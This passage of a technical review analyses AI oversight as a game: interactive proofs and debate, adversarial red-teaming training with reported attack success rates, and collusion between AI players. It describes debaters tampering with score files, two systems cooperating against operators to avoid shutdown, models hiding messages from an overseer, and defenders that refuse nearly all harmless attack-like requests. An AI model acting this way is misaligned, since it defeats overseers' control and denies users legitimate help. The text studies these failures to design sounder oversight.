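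In all of these experiments the verifier was a trained model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace it with a fallible person who questions one AI model. Their protocol accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. That limit has to hold however the model answers, so soundness is still a worst-case guarantee.

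For example, to check whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, the person can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. If the person also makes a mistake in 2% of checks, a wrong product has at most about a 4% chance (0.52⁵) of passing five checks, and a correct one has about a 90% chance (0.98⁵). With ten checks, these chances fall to about 0.1% and 82%. More checks protect better against a dishonest prover, but they also make an honest one fail more often. Zhang and colleagues have so far tried the approach only with AI models on both sides. Whether the accepted answers were more accurate depended on the task and the models.

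### How much conflict does the game need?

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives a general definition of prover-verifier games that covers both debate and the original version. The deciding verifier must aim for the true answer, the verifiers must be unable to solve the problem alone, and any prover must be able to solve it. The players' objectives must also be "not fully aligned", which requires only that some change in play would help a verifier without helping one of the provers. The definition therefore includes games with exactly opposed payoffs as well as games where the prover and verifier disagree about only one claim in a million.

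Hammond and Adam-Day also show that Anil and colleagues' result depends on strong assumptions, including that the verifier never accepts a false claim. Practical proof systems allow small errors. Let C be the highest probability of rejecting any true claim, and S the highest probability of accepting any false one. A proof system is valid if C + S is below 1, because repeating it can then make both probabilities small. They prove that once errors are possible, being an equilibrium of the original game with the verifier moving first is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity.

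A valid system doesn't have to be an equilibrium. Its prover may miss some chances to deceive, in which case the prover isn't playing its best reply, but the verifier's guarantee still holds.

The published example for the other half of the proof appears to contain an error, because the prover has a better reply than the one it supposedly chooses. A simpler example can replace it. Suppose the verifier can mix three rules that all accept the ordinary true claims and differ only on three other claims.

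| | Common false claim | Rare true claim | Rare false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Rule B | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Rule C | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Choosing between rules A and B by coin toss gives a valid system. It accepts every true claim and rejects each false one half the time, so a false claim has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving ten repetitions. But rule B is wrong about the common false claim. If the two rare claims are equally likely and the common one comes up more than twice as often as either, a verifier that minimises its average logarithmic loss tosses a coin between A and C instead. It then accepts each rare claim half the time, so its verdicts don't show which of the two is true, however many times the test is repeated.

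The original game scores players on average, but a proof system has to work on every claim. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use worst-case losses in a new protocol and let the verifier ask several rounds of questions. The verifier minimises C + S and the prover minimises C − S, so they share an interest in getting true claims accepted (C) but are in a zero-sum contest over false ones (S). A proof system is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier moving first. A second version uses two provers that have the same loss but can't communicate. Further variants try to prevent the verifier from learning anything beyond the answer, which could make it harder to copy a company's model by questioning it.

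In their first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs (networks of points and lines) were the same apart from how their points were labelled. With the new single-prover protocol, the verifier became almost perfect, while the other protocols brought no improvement. But this task suits a verifier that can ask questions, because it can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The original one-message game doesn't allow such questions.

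The second experiment is closer to real oversight. GPT-4o models acted as provers, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini acted as the verifier, which judged whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically an edit of about seven characters. The two new protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, and the one with two isolated provers had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. But when the researchers changed the training method so that the verifier sometimes saw the true answer, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, and debate did particularly well in the worst case. The ranking of the protocols may therefore depend as much on how the models are trained as on their incentives.

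### What a weak verifier can check

Complexity theory gives a cleaner comparison, for provers with unlimited computing power and a verifier that runs in polynomial time. Gutoski collects the main results for one prover, for opposed provers with private messages, and for isolated provers on the same side. EXP is the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and NEXP is the class whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. PSPACE lies inside EXP, which lies inside NEXP, and researchers widely believe all three are different.

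| Relation between the provers | Problems the verifier can check | What the guarantee relies on |
|---|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE | Questions the prover can't predict |
| Opposed provers, public messages (debate) | PSPACE | The prover with the truth on its side plays well |
| Opposed provers, private messages | EXP | The same, and each prover sees only its own messages |
| Provers on the same side who can't communicate | NEXP | Isolation |

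Opposition is therefore not always the strongest design. The provers are equally opposed in the second and third rows, so the step from PSPACE to EXP comes from keeping their messages private. *Competing Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* also states that this model assumes the prover who is right is honest and follows the protocol. The model in the last row doesn't need that assumption, since both provers can try to deceive the verifier and can agree on a plan beforehand.

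For example, suppose two isolated provers claim that the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The verifier picks a line at random and asks the first prover for the colours of both ends. It asks the second prover for the colour of one end, also chosen at random. It rejects the claim if the first prover gives both ends the same colour or if the provers disagree.

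The second prover doesn't know which line the verifier picked, so its answers define a single fixed colouring. If the claim is false, at least one line joins two points of the same colour. When the verifier picks that line, the first prover must either admit the fault or contradict the second prover about one end, and the verifier notices such a contradiction at least half the time. With 100 lines, each test catches a false claim with probability at least 1/200, and a thousand tests catch it with probability above 99%. The proof for NEXP is much more complicated, because the object can be exponentially large and the verifier has to make any lie visible in many places.

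The provers in this test have identical interests, so neither gains by exposing the other. If they could talk after hearing their questions, they could invent two different colours for the ends of whichever line the verifier asked about. The guarantee therefore depends on controlling what each prover knows rather than on the individual incentives that debate relies on.

### When the task depends on human judgement

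This ranking assumes that someone can write the whole task down as a computation. But much of what an overseer cares about depends on human judgement, which computer scientists model as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Debate's PSPACE result still holds when the computation can consult an oracle. The single-prover result doesn't, as *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out, and neither does the NEXP result for isolated provers. This is a serious argument for opposed provers.

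Chen, Kalai and Xi nevertheless make a single prover work for robust tasks, where the result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the verdict on a long contract depends on 10,000 human judgements and would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. A prover that supplies a list of judgements leading to the wrong verdict must have falsified more than 100. If the verifier has people check 300 of them at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. The prover must also show that the verdict follows from the list, and most of the paper's mathematics deals with this step. The method doesn't work for tasks where one wrong judgement can change the result, much as prover-estimator debate can't handle unstable arguments.

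*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get the benefits of isolation from a single AI system. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks another. If the model has no outside storage that survives the rewinding, it has no record of the first question and can't adapt its second answer to it. For robust tasks, the verifier can then check answers efficiently without assuming that any prover is truthful.

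In their experiment, the verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, even for a computation that would otherwise take 67 million. Verification was faster than redoing the computation only when the computation took more than about seven million queries. The oracle was a simple classifier of handwritten digits. It is still unknown whether important human judgements can be arranged into robust computations of this kind.

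### Paying provers to check each other

A designer can also choose payments that are neither opposed nor shared. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, illustrate this with the same three-colour problem. The verifier asks the first prover whether a colouring exists. If the prover says no, it gets $1 and the game ends. If it says yes, it must supply a colouring, which the second prover checks.

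| After the first prover supplies a colouring | First prover | Second prover |
|---|---|---|
| Second prover approves it | $2 | $1 |
| Second prover points out a real fault | $0 | $2 |
| Second prover points out a false fault | $2 | $0 |

The second prover earns most by approving a valid colouring and exposing a faulty one. The first prover foresees this, so it supplies a valid colouring if there is one, earning $2, and otherwise says there is none, earning $1. The verifier only has to check the two points the second prover names. In a zero-sum game, the second prover would lose by confirming a correct answer, as the critic does in Google DeepMind's debate experiment.

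If such payments make every wrong answer cost a prover a noticeable amount, the verifier can solve any problem that takes polynomial time with NEXP answers, even when each question depends on earlier answers. This covers everything in the table of proof systems. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) had earlier paid the provers as a team in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*. With the same kind of penalty, that design handles only questions fixed in advance, because a team might answer one question wrongly to earn more on a later one.

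Unlike soundness, these guarantees depend on what the provers want. A prover that values deceiving the verifier at more than $1 may lie anyway. The guarantees also depend on the provers not making a deal. If no valid colouring exists, the provers get $1 in total by playing honestly, but $3 if the first supplies a faulty colouring and the second approves it.

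## Red teaming and adversarial training

Much recent work on red teaming doesn't use zero-sum rewards, even though the attacker and the defender seem to agree about nothing, unlike a prover and a verifier, which agree about true claims. One reason for using rewards that don't add up to a constant is that a model can resist every attack by being useless. Another is that training can't directly use the error rate that researchers care about.

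### The min-max objective

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. The standard version comes from image recognition. A classifier with parameters θ has to give an image X its correct label Y, and an attacker may add a change η to the image, of size at most ε. The defender solves

min_θ E[ max_{‖η‖ ≤ ε} error(θ, X + η, Y) ],

where the error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over images. If a classifier scores 0.3 on this objective, no attacker who stays within ε can make it mislabel more than 30% of images on average. This is a worst-case guarantee.

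With language models, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender reads it before replying. Liu and colleagues model this as a zero-sum game in which the defender gets −1 for an unsafe reply and 0 or more for a safe one. They prove that in a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt. If it replied unsafely to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would get −1. The defender could do better by always refusing, which gets it at least 0, so this can't be an equilibrium.

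"Safe" here means whatever the reward model scores as safe. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, which is hard to find for neural networks.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Suppose instead that it answers a certain prompt usefully nine times in ten, scoring 0.5, and unsafely the tenth time, scoring −1. Its average is 0.35. If another prompt would limit the defender to 0, the attacker has no reason to send this one, and the unsafe reply can remain in equilibrium. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by using subgame perfect equilibrium, which also requires the defender to have a best reply to prompts the attacker never sends. Under that requirement, if the defender always has a safe fallback that scores at least 0, every reply it might give also scores at least 0.

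That argument doesn't depend on the attacker's reward, so the guarantee for each prompt doesn't require a zero-sum game. Opposed rewards help in practice because they give the attacker an incentive to find the prompts the defender still handles badly.

### Refusing everything

Both proofs use refusal as the fallback, but if the score counts only successful attacks, a defender that refuses every request gets a perfect score. Even if useful answers earn extra, refusing everything can still be part of a Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the attacker sends only prompts for which refusal is the best reply, and the defender loses nothing by refusing the other prompts, which it never receives.

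Some trained models come close to this. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, tested a model from an earlier method, Lifelong Safety Alignment, which also trains an attacker and a defender. Only 0.1% of the attacks in one standard set succeeded against it, but it helped with only 11.2% of harmless requests worded to look like attacks.

Rewarding the defender for helping with harmless requests may not be enough to solve this problem if the attacker can word harmful and harmless requests so similarly that the defender can't tell them apart. The table gives the defender's payoffs in that case.

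| | Request is harmful | Request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Defender answers | −5 | +1 |
| Defender refuses | +1 | −1 |

If the defender is rewarded for helpfulness but the attacker earns a point only when the defender answers a harmful request, the game is general-sum. Any chance of an answer leads the attacker to send only harmful requests, so the defender's best reply is to refuse. In equilibrium, the defender refuses every ambiguous prompt. The reward for helpfulness doesn't change this outcome, because the attacker never gives the defender a reason to pursue it.

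The game becomes zero-sum again if the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's, so that the attacker also gains when the defender refuses a harmless request. A defender that answers with probability p gets 1 − 6p on harmful requests and 2p − 1 on harmless ones. At p = 1/4, both payoffs are −1/2. Refusing everything guarantees only −1, so it is no longer optimal.

A designer can also decide how many harmless requests the defender sees, instead of leaving this to the attacker. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, mix ordinary harmless requests into the defender's training and reward helpful answers to them. The attacker doesn't rewrite these requests, so the defender gets little practice with harmless requests that look like attacks. In tests, the trained defender refused more of these attack-like requests than the original model did, but still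 answered most of them. The original model complied with 99.2%, compared with 95.6% after training against a smaller attacker and 88.8% after training against a larger one.

### When the attacker maximises the wrong quantity

Even when usefulness isn't an issue, as with image classifiers, nobody can train on the min-max objective directly. The error is either 0 or 1, so a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Trainers therefore replace it with a smooth loss that is never smaller than the error. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. When the classifier picks the wrong label, p is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least 1.

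The defender can safely minimize a loss in place of the classification error, because the loss is an upper bound on the error. If the defender gets the average loss down to 0.05, it mislabels at most 5% of images. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that maximizing the same loss can mislead the attacker, because a high upper bound on the error doesn't mean that there is an error.

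Suppose there are ten labels and an attacker is choosing between two changes to an image. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09, and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier is very unsure but still right, and its loss is 3.18. The second gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. The classifier is now wrong, but its loss is only 1.03. An attacker that maximises the loss picks the first change and misses the error. The defender then trains on an example the classifier already gets right, and a researcher who tests with this attacker will overestimate how robust the classifier is.

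Robey and colleagues' remedy has two levels. At the lower level, the attacker takes each wrong label in turn and looks for the change that maximises

(score of the wrong label) − (score of the correct label).

The attacker then keeps the change with the largest difference. The classifier is wrong if that difference is positive, and no allowed change can fool it if the difference is negative. Using the probabilities above as scores, the differences are −0.01 and +0.02, so the attacker now picks the second change. At the upper level, the defender minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on the images the attacker has chosen.

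The two players now optimise different quantities, which is why the paper calls the game non-zero-sum. Their underlying goals are still exactly opposed, because the attacker is looking for errors and the defender is trying to avoid them. The paper is therefore an argument about how to implement a zero-sum game with smooth functions, and it gives no reason to think attackers and defenders share interests.

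Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with ten labels. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under a standard attack peaked at 46.7% and fell to 39.9% by the end of training. With the new method, it peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%, so the method prevented most of the late decline but didn't raise the peak. The lower-level attack, used by itself on nine leading classifiers, gave estimates of robustness within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that uses far more computation.

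A negative difference rules out errors only if the attacker finds the true maximum for each label, and a gradient search through a neural network may miss it. The method also needs a separate search for every wrong label. That means nine searches for CIFAR-10, but there is no short list of all the harmful things a language model could write.

Language-model training has a related problem, because it uses an automatic grader's verdict as a proxy for real harm. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker got the grader to record a violation by asking for a reply in Chinese. Such an attack raises the attacker's reward without exposing a weakness that anyone needs to fix.

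### Training both language models together

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful content, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the negative of these points, so it wins if the defender refuses a harmless request.

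The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the original request's intent, and the defender has no corresponding reward. Liu and colleagues interpret this reward and the format rewards as penalties that enforce the rules of the game. If the penalties are heavy enough, the players stay close to the rules, and the safety theorem applies approximately to the rest of the game.

Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models and uses a general-sum reward. The table shows a simplified version of the difference for harmful requests.

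| Defender's reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe redirection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker does just as well by confusing the defender into writing gibberish as by getting real harmful help. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, and neither player is rewarded for gibberish. In this simplified version, the two rewards add up to 1 unless the defender writes gibberish, so the game departs from a constant sum only in an outcome that neither player wants.

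The objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam's own scoring. Suppose its classifier labels gibberish as harmless but not as a refusal, and the two parts of the score have equal weight. On a harmful request, gibberish then gives the attacker a score halfway between those for a refusal and for harmful help, so the attacker still scores higher by eliciting real harm. The gibberish problem comes from what the defender's score counts as failure, and a better zero-sum score could also reduce it.

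On a harmless request, though, the same scoring would give the defender the top score for gibberish, so Self-RedTeam's game does little to protect the quality of answers. When Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with self-play alone, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger one, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. They brought it back to 38.1% by adding training outside the game, in which the model imitated its original answers to harmless questions. But this also raised the success rate of attacks in the WildJailbreak collection from 27.2% to 37.2%.

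In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues add a penalty for straying from the starting model and argue that the game then has a unique Nash equilibrium. But in their derivation, the defender's equilibrium reply depends on the original request and on whether it was harmful, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. The result therefore leaves out the ambiguity that makes defence difficult. It also doesn't guarantee safety. With the penalty they use, a reply's probability relative to one that scores a point higher falls to about 1/22,000 of what it was in the starting model, but never to zero.

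### Comparing the results

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. HarmBench is another collection of attacks, and Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to difficult requests.

| | Original model | Self-RedTeam (zero-sum) | AdvGame (general-sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
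| Help with harmless requests that look like attacks | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Arena-Hard score | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

AdvGame is clearly safer here and loses little usefulness. Both methods did worse on a Llama model, where the rate of helping with harmless requests that look like attacks fell from 98.8% to about 70%. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own training run on the same model, so the details of training and testing seem to matter a lot.

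This comparison doesn't show that general-sum rewards are better, because the methods differ in several other ways. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of in pairs, and to 49.5% when the current models generated the training examples instead of a running average of recent versions. None of these experiments isolated the effect of the reward rule. Pairwise judging and averaging recent versions of the models probably explain more of AdvGame's advantage than general-sum rewards do.

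The evidence that a learning attacker helps Self-RedTeam is also mixed. For the 14-billion-parameter model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, self-play helped on WildJailbreak (48.9% versus 56.6%), but the HarmBench results were practically the same.

Self-play made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Paulus and colleagues focus instead on their attacker's strength. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded at least once on 55.6% of requests to the original Qwen model, a rate comparable to that of established attack methods.

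### Later versions

Researchers haven't settled on one kind of reward since then. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps one model in both roles and derives complementary rewards from a single safety score. It argues that a zero-sum game makes self-play more stable and prevents both rewards from rising together. But refusals can earn the best safety score, so if nothing else were rewarded, refusing everything would again be optimal.

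Wen and colleagues use separate models, because opposed objectives can pull shared parameters in conflicting directions. They keep a zero-sum core that penalises refusals of harmless requests, and add a format reward for the attacker only.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates if neither model has already been trained in its role, since resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore train the attacker alone first. Their defender is about as safe as AdvGame's on HarmBench but weaker on WildJailbreak. Most of its apparent improvement on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, comes from measuring compliance differently. Their defender complied with 93.6% to 95.6% of requests, against 81.2% for AdvGame's, but they took the AdvGame figure from the earlier paper. The same original model scored 82.4% in that paper and 95.6% in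 their own test.

Their attacker trained against a defender that kept learning, but it also settled on a narrow set of approaches. A changing defender is apparently not enough to keep attacks varied. OpenAI had the same problem with its red-teaming system, GPT-Red, when it used a single defender. Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks by using many defenders with different weaknesses, which forced the attacker to probe each one. In a separate check, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, which suggests that the two sides weren't just cycling through the same strategies.

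For attacks hidden in documents or web pages, GPT-Red's asymmetric rewards avoid the gibberish problem much as AdvGame's do, because the attacker gains nothing by merely making the defender fail at its task. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a setting modelled on a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red's attacks then succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time.

### The people who attack real systems

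An attacker trained to win represents the worst case among the moves its designers allow, rather than a forecast of what people will do to a deployed system. GPT-Red, for example, can change only one search result or a few unprotected files, but it can also query the defender repeatedly and is sometimes given the probability of each word in the defender's reply. A real attacker may know less but have more freedom. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't explore.

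AdvGame shows how much the attacker's allowed moves matter. Its attacker writes only readable text. When Paulus and colleagues attacked the trained Qwen defender with PAIR, an outside method that also writes readable prompts, 7.2% of attacks succeeded. With GCG, which builds unreadable strings of characters, 25.3% succeeded, slightly more than against Self-RedTeam. Testing attacks on live systems could reveal other gaps, but it can also hurt people not involved in the test.

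People's aims also differ from the training reward. The reward may count every successful attack equally, even though one stolen password can do more damage than a thousand rude replies. A defender that minimises the number of successful attacks may therefore fail to stop the most harmful one. For the game to be zero-sum in the overseer's own payoffs, the designer would have to weight each successful attack by the harm it does.

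The attacker's costs also matter. Suppose a successful attack is worth $100 to a thief and each attempt costs $5. The thief gives up once the chance of success falls below 5%, so a defender who cuts that chance from 8% to 4% stops these attacks. An attacker who can try for almost nothing will keep going, and if attempts succeed independently, 50 attempts at 4% each have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success. The defender is better off facing the thief, whose payoffs aren't exactly opposed to the defender's, but can rely on this difference only if it knows what an attempt costs.

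## Shared interests and collusion between the AI players

When two AI systems are supposed to check each other, any departure from exactly opposed payoffs can hurt the overseer, because both systems may gain by cooperating. In other settings, such a departure can help the defender. For example, a thief who gives up when an attack isn't worthwhile is easier to defend against than a pure adversary.

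Two players with exactly opposed payoffs and the same beliefs cannot both expect to gain from colluding. If a joint plan raises one player's expected payoff by 0.2, it lowers the other's by 0.2, so the other refuses. This holds even if the plan involves secret messages, coin tosses or promises. Nobody has to enforce the refusal, which is an advantage over a rule against collusion. But the argument depends on the players' actual preferences being opposed over everything they can do.

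### Where shared interests come from

A model may learn in training to pursue a proxy for its reward. Suppose that after each debate, the software shows a tick next to the winner's name on the judge's screen and writes the winner's name to a file. In training, the screen and the file always agree. Alice has learned to pursue the tick, and Bob has learned to pursue the entry in the file. Their aims are exactly opposed as long as the software works. But if they find a way to edit the file, they can enter Bob's name while the tick appears next to Alice's, and both fully achieve their aims.

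If both debaters had learned to pursue the tick, they would still be opposed, because only one of them can get it. This is a reason to use two copies of one model as debaters, since copies have probably learned the same stand-in goal.

Even debaters that are copies of each other can have a shared interest in tampering with their scores. If the two scores always add up to one in training, a debater that wants a high score behaves just like one that wants to beat its opponent. Their behavior differs only if the debaters can edit the scores so that both get a score of one. Two debaters that want high scores would cooperate to do this, but two that want to beat each other would gain nothing from it.

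The players may also both want to survive. Suppose two AI systems compete for control of a data centre, which is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Their payoffs always sum to 1 unless the operators shut both systems down, which is worth 0 to each. Both systems prefer an even chance of winning to a certain shutdown, so they have a reason to cooperate against the operators. The sum would stay constant if each system valued a joint shutdown at exactly 1/2, but there is no obvious reason why training would produce that value.

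Debaters with exactly opposed payoffs can still share an interest if their beliefs differ. Suppose Alice speaks first and thinks a confused judge sides with the first speaker 60% of the time, while Bob speaks second and thinks a confused judge sides with the second speaker 60% of the time. Each expects to win 60% of confusing debates but only half of clear ones, so both try to confuse the judge, even though at least one of them is mistaken. Copies of one model with the same information are less likely to disagree like this, and a careful debater would also wonder why its opponent wants the judge confused.

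Finally, the players can gain together at someone else's expense. Two petrol stations compete for the same drivers, but both earn more if both raise their prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The review defines AI collusion broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, because simple algorithms can end up cooperating without anything we would call an intention to collude.

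### Payoffs that are almost opposed

Format bonuses and length penalties often make the sum of the players' payoffs vary a little. Suppose this sum always lies between −e and e. Let v be the value of the zero-sum game in which the first player keeps its payoffs and the second receives their negatives.

The first player can still guarantee itself v, because a guarantee depends only on a player's own payoffs. It therefore gets at least v in every equilibrium.

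The second player still has a strategy that limits the first player's payoff to at most v. The two payoffs add up to at least −e, so this strategy gives the second player at least −v − e. The second player must therefore get at least that much in every equilibrium.

Since the payoffs add up to at most e, the first player can't get more than e − (−v − e). Therefore

v ≤ first player's equilibrium payoff ≤ v + 2e,

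and the second player's payoff is within e of −v. The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the first player has no choices and the second picks between the payoff pairs (0, −e) and (2e, −e). The value is 0, but the second player is indifferent and may pick the pair that gives the first player 2e.

The argument uses only the payoff each player can guarantee and the largest possible total payoff, so it also covers average payoffs in repeated play, where the folk theorem's wide range of outcomes shrinks to a narrow band.

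This is reassuring only if e covers every outcome the players can bring about. For the two systems competing for the data centre, the total is 0 or 1, so it varies by 1/2 either side of its midpoint, and the band has a width of 1, which rules out nothing. If the systems also care about survival, a designer who calculates a small e from the reward code has measured the wrong quantity.

Even when e really is small, the bound protects only the players. It says nothing about the judge.

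### Two debaters tell the truth and three lie

Sornwanee's debaters, who care mainly about being selected, show why this matters. Suppose ε, the weight they put on the human's accuracy, is −0.01, so each slightly prefers the human to be wrong. With two debaters, the payoffs add up to 0.98 if the human is right and 1 if the human is wrong, so e is 0.01. Each debater gets 0.49 on average if both tell the truth and 0.50 if both lie. The difference hardly matters to them, but the human is right only if they tell the truth.

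The debaters announce their answers in turn. If they all agree, the human accepts the answer and selects one of the debaters at random. Otherwise, each debater presents one piece of evidence per round for its own answer. Each piece adds 1 to the score of a false answer and slightly more than 1 to the score of the true one. The human adds up the scores without allowing for the debaters having chosen what to show. After enough rounds, the true answer wins if equal numbers of debaters support each answer, and otherwise the majority's answer wins.

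| Debaters' answers | Human's answer | Each truth-teller gets | Each liar gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters: both true | Right | 0.49 | – |
| Two debaters: one true, one false | Right | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Two debaters: both false | Wrong | – | 0.50 |
| Three debaters: all true | Right | 0.32 | – |
| Three debaters: two true, one false | Right | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Three debaters: one true, two false | Wrong | 0 | 0.50 |
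| Three debaters: all false | Wrong | – | 0.33 |

With two debaters, Bob speaks after Alice and earns more by telling the truth than by lying, whether she told the truth (0.49 against −0.01) or lied (0.99 against 0.50). Alice foresees this, so she tells the truth too.

In a three-player version, Carol speaks last. If Alice and Bob agree, she joins them, because a lone dissenter loses. If they disagree, she decides which answer wins. She then sides with the lie, because it gets her 0.50 and the truth gets her 0.49.

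Bob can predict how Carol will respond. If Alice has told the truth, he gets 0.32 by agreeing with her but 0.50 by lying, because Carol will then side with him. If Alice has lied, he gets 0.33 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. He therefore lies in both cases. Alice would get nothing by telling the truth, so she lies too, and the human hears the same wrong answer from all three.

All of this depends on the 0.01 that Carol gains by breaking a tie the wrong way. If ε were +0.01, she would break ties in favour of the truth and all three would be honest. If ε were zero, she would be indifferent, and the theory wouldn't predict which answer the human gets.

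With two debaters, the outcome depends more on which answer is easier to support. Sornwanee also proves a converse result. If the evidence slightly favours the falsehood and the debaters slightly want the human to be right, two debaters both give the wrong answer, while three give the right one. An overseer may be able to test whether true answers are easier to support in a given subject, but she probably can't measure a preference worth a hundredth of a win, so the two-debater design is safer in this model.

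The result for three debaters also depends on the rules. If the human divided time equally between answers rather than between debaters, a single truth-teller would beat two liars, and all three would tell the truth. If the three announced their answers simultaneously, unanimous truth and unanimous falsehood would both be equilibria, because no debater would gain by dissenting alone.

### How AI players coordinate

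Alice and Bob would each gain 0.01 if both lied, but in a single debate each does better by telling the truth. Repeating the debate can change this, as it did for the two models that could report each other's mistakes. Suppose that after each debate, there is another with probability d, and that both debaters follow the rule "lie until the other tells the truth, then tell the truth forever".

Lying every time is worth 0.50/(1 − d) to Bob. If he breaks the rule after Alice has lied, he gets 0.99 in that debate and 0.49 in each later one, for a total of 0.99 + 0.49d/(1 − d). Lying is at least as good for him when d ≥ 0.98, which means an average run of at least 50 debates.

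For other small negative values of ε, the debaters can sustain collusion if d ≥ 1 − 2|ε|. If their preference for human error is a tenth as strong, they need a run ten times as long. The models that checked each other's work needed only d ≥ 1/3, because they gained much more from mutual silence. Making the payoffs nearly opposed is therefore an obstacle to this kind of collusion, but it may not prevent it between systems that meet thousands of times and give weight to later payoffs.

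Simple learning programs can reach such an arrangement without planning it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes simulated sellers that learned to charge high prices although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

Communication alone wouldn't help Alice and Bob in a single debate, since each would gain by breaking a promise to lie, but a binding commitment would. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that AI systems may be able to show each other their code or reasoning, which could make their promises credible. Suppose each debater runs a program with the rule "lie if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise tell the truth". Both then lie, and each gets 0.50. A debater that switches to a different program causes the other to tell the truth and gets at most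 0.49, so neither gains by switching.

Here lying is an equilibrium of a single debate, however small the shared interest is. The example is idealised, because nobody can read a neural network's weights as easily as a one-line rule. But it means that a small e protects much better against threats and habits than against binding commitments.

Overseers can restrict what AI systems say to each other, but models can hide messages in ordinary text. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. Both models are long out of date, so the increase from one to the other matters more than the exact rates. Success rates also rose when the models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Attempts to keep systems apart can fail too. The independent evaluator METR found that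 roughly 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Near-identical copies may be able to coordinate without communicating. A copy can reason that its opponent will probably choose as it does, so if it cooperates, the opponent will probably cooperate too. Evidential decision theory recommends this reasoning. The usual objection is that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each should pick its best reply.

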